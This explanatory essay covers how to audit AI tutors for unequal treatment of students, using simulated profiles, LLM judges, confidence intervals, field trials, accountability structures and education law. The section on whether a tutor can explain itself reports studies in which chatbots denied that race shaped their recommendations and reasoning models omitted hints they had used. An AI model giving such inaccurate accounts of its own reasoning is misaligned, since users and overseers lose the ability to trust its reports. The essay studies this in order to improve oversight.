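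Harvey and colleagues prefer messages from people who speak the dialect. If none are available, they recommend a program such as Multi-VALUE, which changes grammar according to linguists' records of 51 varieties of English. They advise against using a language model to rewrite messages, because such models exaggerate dialect. Both versions of the eighth-grader's letter should contain the same claims and spelling mistakes.

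Tests of a tutor should keep the mistakes in students' writing. Harvey and colleagues audited Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with 720 prompts and found that it gave worse replies to prompts in minority dialects, especially when they contained typos. Rufus correctly answered "is this jacket machine washable?" from the product page, but it answered "this here jacket machine washable?" with links to other jackets. An audit that used only tidy writing could miss a similar fault in a tutor.

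#### Scoring the replies

People can score a sample of the replies and use those scores to check an LLM judge, which then scores the rest. Zhao and colleagues' three raters refined their rubric over four workshops. They then scored conversations without knowing which tutor had written them or how the prompt had described the student.

The judge shouldn't see the label either. If it had the racial preference that Demir and colleagues found in a reward model, it could create a gap between groups or hide one.

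Hiding the label doesn't help if the judge reads some replies less accurately than others. Suppose a tutor asks about evidence in 92% of its replies in both English and Spanish, but the judge misses 5% of these questions in English and 20% in Spanish. The judge would find the question in 87% of the English replies and 74% of the Spanish ones. The tutor would seem to neglect students who chose Spanish, though the difference would come entirely from the judge's errors. An auditor should therefore compare the judge with human raters separately for each language and each kind of reply.

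### A worked audit of one clause

Suppose an auditor has 200 letters about community service and wants to know whether an English-learner label makes the tutor leave out comments on argument. The auditor collects ten replies to each letter, five with the label and five without it, for 2,000 in all.

The clause forbids the tutor from dropping comments on the argument, so a good measure is the share of replies with at least one such comment. The auditor should also report the average number of these comments per reply, in case the tutor keeps one and drops two. The share of all comments that concern the argument would be a poor measure because, like the word shares in *Marked Pedagogies*, it falls if the tutor merely adds comments on language, which the clause allows.

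Suppose 92% of the replies without the label comment on the argument, and 88% of those with it. The auditor works out the change for each letter and averages the 200 changes, which gives −4 percentage points. If the changes have a standard deviation of 20 points:

standard error = 20 ÷ √200 = 1.4

95% confidence interval = −4 ± (1.96 × 1.4) = −6.8 to −1.2

The interval excludes zero, so Zhao and colleagues' rule would record a violation. But the clause allows a drop of up to 5 points, and the true drop could be on either side of that limit. The auditor needs more letters to decide. Here are some other results the auditor might get:

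| Letters | Average change | 95% interval | Any reliable difference is a fault | Clause that allows a 5-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −1 | −3.8 to +1.8 | No violation | Pass |
| 200 | −4 | −6.8 to −1.2 | Violation | Undecided |
| 200 | −12 | −14.8 to −9.2 | Violation | Fail |
| 200 | +6 | +3.2 to +8.8 | Violation | Pass |
| 20 | −4 | −12.8 to +4.8 | No violation | Undecided |

The last row shows a weakness of looking only for reliable differences. A company could avoid a finding of violation by testing so few letters that no difference is reliable. With a set limit on the drop, the tutor passes only if the auditor has enough evidence to rule out a larger one, so the company has a reason to pay for a bigger audit.

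The tutor in the fourth row comments on argument more often for English learners. It passes because the clause forbids only a drop, but the developer should still find out why other students get fewer of these comments.

Harvey and colleagues recommend calculating in advance how many prompts an audit needs. If the label made no difference, this tutor would have about a 94% chance of passing with 200 letters but only a 42% chance with 50. The number of replies to each letter matters less, unless the tutor's wording varies a lot. Harvey and colleagues sent each prompt to Rufus once because it consistently gave the same answer to the same prompt.

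The auditor must also check the permitted change. Suppose 99% of explanations are in Spanish when the student has chosen Spanish, but so are 4% when the prompt contains only the English-learner label. The tutor follows the setting well enough, but it exceeds the 1% limit on using Spanish for students who haven't chosen a language.

### Many clauses and combined attributes

A full audit might make 40 such comparisons. If the auditor counted every statistically significant difference as a fault, a tutor that treated all students alike would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm:

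1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 40 comparisons, a difference would count as statistically significant only if its p-value were below 0.00125. Since a tutor can easily answer more letters, the auditor could instead repeat each suspicious comparison with new ones.

If the tutor has to pass every comparison, a pass needs no such correction. The audit would clear a tutor that breaks one clause only if it were wrong about that clause, and testing 39 others doesn't make that more likely. But each added comparison makes a tutor that obeys every clause more likely to fail. With 200 letters and a 94% chance of passing each comparison, it would pass all 40 only about 9% of the time. With 400 letters, it would pass all 40 about 95% of the time. These calculations treat the comparisons as independent,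 which is only roughly true when they use the same letters.

Students also have more than one attribute, and testing each label separately can miss the effect of combining them. For example, an English-learner label and a dyslexia label might each reduce comments on argument by 2 points, but together reduce them by 9. Zhao and colleagues treated their main labels as separate and acknowledge that a full audit of combinations is still needed.

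Seven yes-or-no labels make 128 combinations, too many to test one by one. An auditor can instead switch each label on or off at random for every letter, then use the replies to estimate the effect of each label and each pair of labels. Rare combinations of three or four labels would still need their own tests, starting with those that occur in the school.

Tests should include some profiles with deliberate errors, since real records contain mistakes. Zhao and colleagues told some tutors that the simulated student's gender was different from the one the student stated. In 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject, the gaps were larger than when the information matched.

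### Audits of tutors and chatbots in use

In *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models*, Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues (2025) audited a real product, the maths tutor LiveHint AI. Its maker, Carnegie Learning, took part in the research, and the company's director of AI engineering describes the results in Digital Promise's *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025).

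The researchers ran LiveHint on several underlying models and sent it messages from simulated students. Some messages included "I am Spanish", some were in Indian English, and some had typos or slang. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more likely than other models to switch to Spanish when a student mentioned being Spanish. It also added explanations and used simpler language when the message had typos or slang.

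Under the specification for the letter, switching to Spanish would be a fault because the student hadn't chosen it. Extra explanation might be allowed, but simpler language would be a fault if the tutor had inferred low ability from slang. The company's director also suggests letting students choose the language instead of having the tutor switch automatically. The account gives no rates, so a school can't tell how often its students would encounter these changes.

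LiveHint's design also lets Carnegie Learning use a different model for each part of the tutor, so an audit of one combination of models doesn't cover another. An audit report should give the model version, the system prompt and the date, and the developer should repeat the audit whenever any part of the tutor changes. Each audit should include some new letters, or the developer may produce a tutor that behaves well only on the old ones.

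Simulated students make such repeats practical and spare real students from biased teaching during the test. But Zhao and colleagues warn that simulated students differ from real ones in the errors they make, how long they persist and how they ask for help. A tutor that asks every simulated student for evidence might still give up on a real one who replies "idk" three times. Zhao and colleagues say passing their benchmark does not certify a tutor as fair.

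#### What students get in real conversations

In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how much help real students got. They scored 14,637 replies from GPT-4o-mini to 203 students working on programming assignments for an American university's introductory AI course. The system prompt was only "You are a helpful assistant".

| Level | What the reply does | Share of replies |
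|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no real help with the task | 2.2% |
| 1 | Prompts the student to think or try | 2.0% |
| 2 | Hints at a concept or the location of an error | 0.3% |
| 3 | Explains an approach that the student must still apply | 40.3% |
| 4 | Gives a complete solution | 55.2% |

More than 95% of the replies gave explanations or solutions. Under the specification for the letter, nearly all replies should be at levels 1 to 3, and a level 4 reply would break the clause against writing sentences for the student to copy. An auditor could use a scale like this to check whether the clause had changed the tutor's behaviour.

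The scale is easier for people to apply than for a model. Two of the researchers agreed on 95% of the 300 replies they both scored, while the automatic classifier matched the agreed human scores only 75% of the time in the final check. In the 300 replies, it mistook 57 complete solutions for explanations and made the opposite mistake 9 times, so the true share of complete solutions is probably above 55%. An audit comparing groups would have to check that the classifier made this mistake equally often for each group.

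Lee and colleagues did not compare groups of students, and such a comparison would be hard to interpret. Students who asked the model to write something got more direct help than students who asked it to check their work. If English learners asked for checks more often than other students, they would get less direct help even from a tutor that ignored their status.

Auditors can send a real student's message to the tutor again with only the identity changed. OpenAI did something similar with names in its 2024 First-Person Fairness study of ChatGPT. It tested six models on 66 tasks in nine domains, using names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. OpenAI found no difference in overall quality, and fewer than 1% of the differences linked to names reflected a harmful stereotype. A language model analyzed the private chats so that researchers could study general patterns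 without reading them. Its ratings matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time for gender stereotypes, but less often for racial ones.

This is reassuring about obvious stereotypes, but much less so about teaching. If ChatGPT asked Emily for evidence and told Lakisha "Great start!", neither reply would look like a stereotype. The Hechinger Report noted that such differences in Tan and colleagues' results are hard to notice in one comment but clear across hundreds. OpenAI also acknowledges that its study was mainly in English and that information other than names may affect the replies. The company still includes a First-Person Fairness evaluation in its 2026 safety report on the GPT-5.6 models, so the basic tools for repeating such tests after each release exist. A tutoring company could add its own clauses to that evaluation.

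### Do equal replies lead to equal learning?

A tutor can pass every test of its replies and still help some groups less than others. Lee and colleagues ask separately whether a new design changes the help students get and whether that change improves learning. Adding the average level of help to earlier achievement and the students' own messages explained only 1 to 2 percentage points more of the variation in exam scores, and none of these improvements was statistically significant. But nearly all the replies were at the top two levels of help, so the study could not show what more hinting would do.

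A trial at the University of Maryland shows why schools should measure learning directly. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the university wanted to test its AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, studied 2,379 undergraduates in the classes of 30 instructors. Half the instructors, chosen at random, added the assistant to their classes in autumn 2025.

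In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the online course system by 0.90. The estimated drop in grades was larger for first-generation students (the first in their family to attend college).

Liu, Sweet and colleagues suggest that the tutor displaced other learning activities. If so, it could have harmed first-generation students more than their classmates without giving them worse replies, and an audit of the replies would find nothing wrong. For example, a first-generation student who stops reading the class discussion board may lose their main source of advice about how the course works, while a classmate can ask a parent.

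The group result is less certain than the number of students suggests, because the university assigned the tutor to instructors rather than individual students, so a few unusual classes could have a large influence. The trial also compared a tutor with no tutor, so it doesn't show which teaching behaviour would have prevented the loss. Unequal effects are not inevitable. Meyer, Page and colleagues found in *Let's Chat* that messages from a simpler, non-generative chatbot raised grades in large undergraduate courses, with generally consistent effects across student groups.

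Groups may also differ in whether they use a tutor at all. Barshay describes a study of Goblins, a maths tutor offered to 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona, which seemed to reach English learners and students with disabilities, who are often hard to engage. Jing Liu, who worked on both studies, suspects it helped that students could talk to the tutor in Spanish and other languages. Regular users scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in maths than similar students, but greater motivation may explain the difference. An audit that sends the same number of messages for every group can't detect such differences in use.

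To test a written stance, researchers could randomly assign students to either a tutor that follows the specification or the same model with its usual prompt. They would then test the students without the tutor and compare the two groups' gains. The researchers would need to know which students were English learners, but the tutor would not.

The test should come some time after the tutoring. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, a 2026 trial with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Hamilton County, the researchers tested students a week later and included material they hadn't practised. During practice, students with AI help attempted fewer questions but got a higher share of them right. Accuracy during practice could have made the AI look better than it was, because that measure leaves out the questions those students never reached.

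Comparing groups requires many more students than measuring an average effect. If p is one group's share of the students:

students needed to compare two groups' gains = students needed for the average gain ÷ (p × (1 − p))

A trial that randomly assigns individual students needs about 800 of them for an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of that size between the gains of two groups takes about 3,100 students if the groups are of equal size. It takes about 8,700 if the comparison is between English learners and other students and English learners are a tenth of the total, and more if whole classes are assigned the same tutor. Few schools are that large, so several districts would have to run the trial together and agree beforehand which groups to compare.

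## Who answers for the tutor's stance, and to whom?

Suppose a parent discovers that the tutor asked most of the class for evidence about grades but gave their child, an English learner, only a correction of the lowercase "i". The tutor's stance is accountable if four things hold:

1. The parent can find out who is responsible for it.
2. Whoever is responsible gives reasons for the difference.
3. The parent can challenge those reasons before someone with the power to reject them.
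4. If the reasons fail, someone has to fix the tutor and make up for what the student missed.

The political scientist Mark Bovens similarly defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, which can question it, judge it and impose consequences. But fining a software company wouldn't teach the student to support a claim, so repair must be a separate requirement.

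### Who meets these conditions today?

No single party meets all four.

| | Responsible for | Can give reasons for | Hears challenges from | Can repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | The model's general behaviour | Its published rules, which don't rank comments on an essay | Mainly the firms that pay for the model | The model itself |
| Education software firm | The product it sells to the school | The system prompt, which it usually keeps private | Mainly the school | The prompt and the data in it |
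| School authority | The education it provides, by law | Its decision to buy the product | Parents, regulators and courts | Its contract, or the decision to use the tutor at all |
| Teacher | The assignment and the class settings | The teacher's own choices | Students and parents | This student's next lesson |

The parent will probably go to the teacher, who can ask the missing question the next morning but can't see why the tutor left it out. The two companies could find the cause, but neither has to explain it to a parent.

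Model companies assign responsibility for some other risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how companies that follow the EU's code for general-purpose models should divide four jobs: overseeing risks, owning them, monitoring them and providing assurance that the controls work. But that part of the code covers only systemic risks, meaning harms on a very large scale, so it does not require anyone to own the risk that a tutor asks English learners for less evidence.

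### Can the tutor explain itself?

The parent could also ask the tutor whether the child's background affected the comment, but an early test suggests the answer would be of little use. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent about 120,000 invented requests for university or neighbourhood recommendations to chatbots of that time. Some users stated their race, and others only hinted at it, for example by mentioning an organisation that mostly serves Black communities. The researchers then asked each chatbot whether race had influenced its recommendations.

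The table shows the average share of Black residents in the neighbourhoods that four of the models recommended to Black users.

| Model | User gave no sign of race | Model denied that race mattered | Model admitted that race mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9% | 12.4% | 46.5% |

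The models tended to admit the influence when it was large and deny it when it was smaller. When users had only hinted at their race, the models admitted an influence at most 7.7% of the time. These findings are averages, so they don't prove that any particular denial was false. Some denials may well have been true, but a user who gets one can't tell whether it is. For example, when GPT-4o mini denied an influence, its university recommendations to Black users were almost the same as when it had no sign of race.

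Later studies found related failures. In tests by Neplenbroek and colleagues, models rarely named a race they had inferred. Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps in models' decisions about job candidates, but no sign of those gaps in the models' written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the right answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may disclose such influences more often, but disclosure would not solve the whole problem.

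When a student asks, "Did you write that because I'm Hispanic?", the model writes an answer that fits the conversation. To find out whether the label "Hispanic" affected the comment, someone would have to generate the comment again many times without it, which the model doesn't do. Its answer could therefore be wrong whether it says yes or no. A rule that requires correct answers, like the one in OpenAI's Model Spec, can't give the model this missing information.

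The software that assembles the prompt can keep an exact record of what went into it. A useful disclosure would combine that record with the results of an audit:

> The tutor based this comment on your letter and your choice to get explanations in Spanish. It didn't receive your grades or your school record. In October's audit, it asked students for evidence equally often whether or not they had chosen Spanish.

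The disclosure's second sentence comes from the record and its last from the audit. The disclosure needs both sources because the record can't show what the model inferred from the sentence about the clinic.

### What education products disclose

Education companies disclose much more about where students' data goes than about how their tools teach. McGraw Hill, a textbook publisher, tells schools that the model behind its Teacher Assistant has no access to personally identifiable information, and that it keeps records of the prompts and replies for a year. It also says that each of the tool's actions, such as finding extra practice on fractions, relies on a "proprietary, lengthy prompt" designed to minimise bias, but schools can't read that prompt.

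MagicSchool, which sells AI tools to schools, promises not to profile students unless it is "strictly necessary" for a service a school or teacher has requested. Its *Notice of Magic School’s Practices Relating to Children’s Online Privacy* also rules out collecting sensitive data from students without a specific educational purpose. These are real limits, but writing simpler comments for English learners might count as a requested service, and a parent couldn't tell from the notice whether MagicSchool does this.

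Khan Academy goes further in one respect by telling children who use Khanmigo that their parents can see their chats, and so can any teachers and school administrators involved. A parent can therefore read every comment the tutor wrote to their child, but not what it would have written if another student had submitted the same letter.

Google's published prompt from the LearnLM trial and ChatGPT's list of sources each provide some of the information a school needs, but neither is a current, dated account of how a tutor's comments vary with student attributes.

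### What can a teacher's review catch?

Tan recommends that teachers review AI feedback before students see it. As The Hechinger Report points out, this slows the feedback down, and speed is one of the main reasons for using the tools. A teacher with five classes of 30 who spent two minutes on each student's feedback would need five hours, and by then many students would have moved on to other work.

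Review also catches some faults much better than others. A teacher will notice "girls like us" or a wrong explanation of a comma. A missing question is harder to notice, and a difference between groups is harder still. The invented tutor described earlier comments on the argument in 92% of its replies to most students and 88% of its replies to English learners. If each student in a class of 30 with six English learners got one reply, the comment would be missing, on average, from about two replies to the other students and fewer than one to the English learners. A teacher who read every word would still see nothing wrong. Teachers can also bring their own bias to the review.

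The teacher's time would do more good if the software held back only some of the comments. Every student could get the question about evidence immediately, because it doesn't depend on any attribute. The teacher would review any comment that used a school record, and any reply in which an automatic check found praise but no question, before the student saw it. The teacher could read a few of the remaining comments after students received them. No study has tested this arrangement, and the automatic check would make mistakes.

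Teachers can also review a tutor before any student uses it. New York City has a one-year ban on student use of AI tools in most of its schools. According to Education Week (2026), the union leader Michael Mulgrew wants teachers who already have AI training to examine the materials before the city considers lifting the ban. Reviewing a tutor in advance would take far less time than checking every comment, and it would let teachers compare replies to the same letter under different profiles, which they never see in an ordinary class.

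### What students and parents should control

A student should be able to see everything the tutor uses about them, but shouldn't be able to switch off the lesson.

| | See | Correct | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from the school record | Yes, with the source | Yes, through the school | Yes, for tutoring |
| Stored guesses, such as "prefers short comments" | Yes | Yes, at once | Yes |
| Language, format and form of address | Yes | Yes, at once | Yes |
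| Support that the school has agreed to provide | Yes | Yes, through the school | For a session, but the school must keep offering it |
| The question about evidence | Yes | The student can dispute it with the teacher | No |

Correcting a tutor's guess about a student should be easier than correcting a school record, because the school may have evidence for the record. If the tutor guesses that a student prefers short comments, for example, the student should be able to correct it without proof.

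Parents and students will sometimes disagree. A younger child needs a parent to make most of these choices, while a 16-year-old may have good reasons to write about something they haven't discussed at home. Giving parents full access to chats, as Khanmigo does, protects children from harmful conversations, but it may also stop a student from writing an honest essay about their family. To judge whether the tutor is fair, a parent needs to see the facts it used, its comments and the audit results, but not every draft.

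### American law

For a public school in the United States, the law pushes towards blindness for race and requires awareness of language and disability.

| Student attribute | Main law | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Equal Protection Clause; Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | No different treatment by race, except in very narrow circumstances |
| Sex | Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972 | No sex discrimination in education, with some exceptions |
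| Limited English | Equal Educational Opportunities Act of 1974 | Appropriate action to overcome language barriers |
| Disability | Individuals with Disabilities Education Act; Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 | Suitable education and support for each eligible student |
| Anything in the school record | Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) | Privacy for the record, and access to it for parents |

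#### Race

A public school that sorts students by race must show that doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test that few policies pass. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court applied this test to race-conscious university admissions programs and struck them down. It held private universities that take federal money to the same test under Title VI. A district that put "give Black students more encouragement" in a system prompt would very probably lose in court. An instruction to give every student wise feedback avoids this problem because it doesn't classify students by race.

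The Court also allowed universities to consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, if the university credits the individual's experience or character and not the race itself. That ruling was about admissions, but the same distinction would support the tutor's earlier comment to the student who wrote about being one of four Black students in the grade, because the tutor treated the experience as evidence for the student's argument.

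Courts have much less guidance if nobody wrote a racial rule but the model's comments still requested less evidence from Black students. A parent could argue that the school is treating students differently by race, because changing the racial label in the prompt changes the comment. The school could reply that nobody intended this, and under *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. A school can avoid most of this argument by keeping race out of the prompt.

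It can still use race to check the results. In *Parents Involved v. Seattle* (2007), Justice Anthony Kennedy, whose vote decided the case, wrote that schools may track students' performance by race.

#### Language and disability

*Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the leading American ruling against treating everyone identically, was also decided under Title VI. San Francisco had given many students who spoke Chinese and little English the same lessons as everyone else, with no extra help. The Supreme Court held that identical teaching was not equal treatment when some students couldn't understand it. *Sandoval* later cast doubt on part of the reasoning, but Congress had already put the duty to overcome language barriers into the Equal Educational Opportunities Act.

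A tutor whose output never varies with a student's identity could therefore be a problem if a school relied on it to teach English learners. The law doesn't require comments in Spanish, and schools have considerable choice over methods. But under a test from *Castañeda v. Pickard* (1981), which many courts have followed, a programme must rest on sound educational theory, have enough resources and, after a fair trial, overcome the language barrier. A school that never checks whether its tutor helps English learners would find it hard to show that the barrier is being overcome.

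A school must give disabled students the support it has agreed to, whichever software it uses, and may not treat that support as an excuse to expect less of them. In *Endrew F. v. Douglas County School District* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a child's programme must be "appropriately ambitious" in light of the child's circumstances. That standard supports reading comments aloud to a student with dyslexia, but counts against leaving out the question about grades.

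#### Student records

According to MOREnet's *Case Studies in AI* (2025), FERPA requires schools to protect education records and give parents access to them. Parents can also ask a school to correct a record that is inaccurate or misleading. Students take over these rights when they turn 18 or enter college. A tutoring chat that the school stores under a student's name probably counts as an education record, though this may depend on who keeps it and for how long.

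FERPA lets a school share records with a tutoring company without the parents' consent if the company does work that the school would otherwise do itself, handles the records under the school's direct control, and uses them only for that purpose. Parents can readily see the record under FERPA, but the law gives them little help in getting any harm repaired. They can't sue under it, as the Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002). They can complain to the Department of Education, which can cut off federal funds but has very rarely, if ever, done so.

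### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. In education, these include systems for deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, setting the level of education a student will get, and detecting cheating in tests. Their makers will have to manage risks, control the quality of data and allow for human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities, which should include many state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030.

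These duties would probably not apply to a tutor that only comments on drafts. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify grading that counts towards a final result as high-risk, but not personalised feedback or tutoring. The same tutor would count as high-risk under the draft if it also sent the teacher a report at the end of each unit and the teacher used the report to decide grades.

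The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The line is also open to criticism, because a student who gets spelling corrections all year instead of questions about evidence may earn a lower grade even if the tutor never graded anything.

Some rules already apply to ordinary tutors. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Students therefore learn that the tutor is an AI, but not how it treats different students. The EU AI Act also prohibits systems that infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission reads this as covering inferences from biometric data such as a face or voice, so a tutor may not judge from a student's voice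 that they are bored, but may ask why they stopped after three sentences.

The 2026 amendments also support separating teaching from checking. They let companies and schools process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias in systems that aren't high-risk. This is allowed only if other data, including invented data, would be inadequate, nobody else receives the sensitive data, and the company or school deletes it afterwards. Most tests of a tutor's replies can use invented profiles, so they wouldn't qualify. A study of whether real students from different ethnic groups learn equally well from the tutor is more likely to qualify. The amendments permit such checks but don't require them.

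Even companies that want to comply early have little to guide them. A system that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the duties that standard covers, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management.

### England's standards and the power of the buyer

In England, the Department for Education's product safety standards, *Generative AI* (updated January 2026), make the supplier that deals with the school responsible for assurance, even if the fault lies in another company's model. Under the standards, suppliers should have a formal complaints procedure, test new versions before release and publish their policies on safety decisions. Their products should also log prompts and responses.

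Several of the standards concern a tutor's stance. By default, a product should give hints before answers and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should avoid flattery such as "That's a brilliant idea", a rule that would exclude many of the comments that replaced criticism in the audits. It should remember what students write only where that is relevant to learning or monitoring.

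Two other standards would make culturally responsive teaching and wise feedback harder. Products shouldn't prompt students to disclose personal matters, so a tutor could discuss the clinic once the student had mentioned it, but should be careful about asking students to describe their family life. Products should also avoid "I" statements that make software sound like a person, so the earlier sample of wise feedback, "I'm holding it to that standard", would need new wording, such as "These comments hold your letter to that standard." Whether students would trust the reworded message as much is unknown.

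The standards are guidance, and when they came out, Davies (2026) suspected in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* that many tools in schools did not yet meet them. The Equality Act 2010, which is binding, forbids schools to discriminate and requires reasonable adjustments for disabled pupils. It also allows proportionate "positive action" for groups that face a disadvantage, and government guidance cites catch-up classes for Roma children as an example. An English school therefore has more freedom than an American one to take ethnicity into account, though it would still have to show that a different comment on the same letter was a proportionate way to help.

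Where the law leaves a gap, buyers can fill it with a contract. The American Federation of Teachers has negotiated terms with Microsoft under which, as Education Week reports, companies could not train models on student data, apart from specific safety-related data. Other companies that process the data would also have to encrypt it. A school could use the same kind of contract to govern teaching. It could require:

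- a named person at the company who answers questions about the tutor's comments;
- the current system prompt, and notice before it changes;
- a new audit whenever the company changes the model;
- a deadline for correcting any failure, with the tutor switched off for that assignment if the company misses it;
- a list of the students whom the failure affected, so that their teachers can give them the comments they missed.

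A single school has little power to insist on this, and a company may refuse to reveal a prompt that competitors could copy. The company could instead show the prompt in confidence to an auditor the school chooses, and give parents a plain description of what the tutor does differently and for whom. Large districts and groups of schools are more likely to get such terms, especially before they sign a contract. The last item also depends on the company keeping its logs long enough to find the affected students, while privacy rules favour deleting them early. Keeping the logs until the end of the school year and then deleting them would be a reasonable compromise, because a teacher can still act on a missing question in May.
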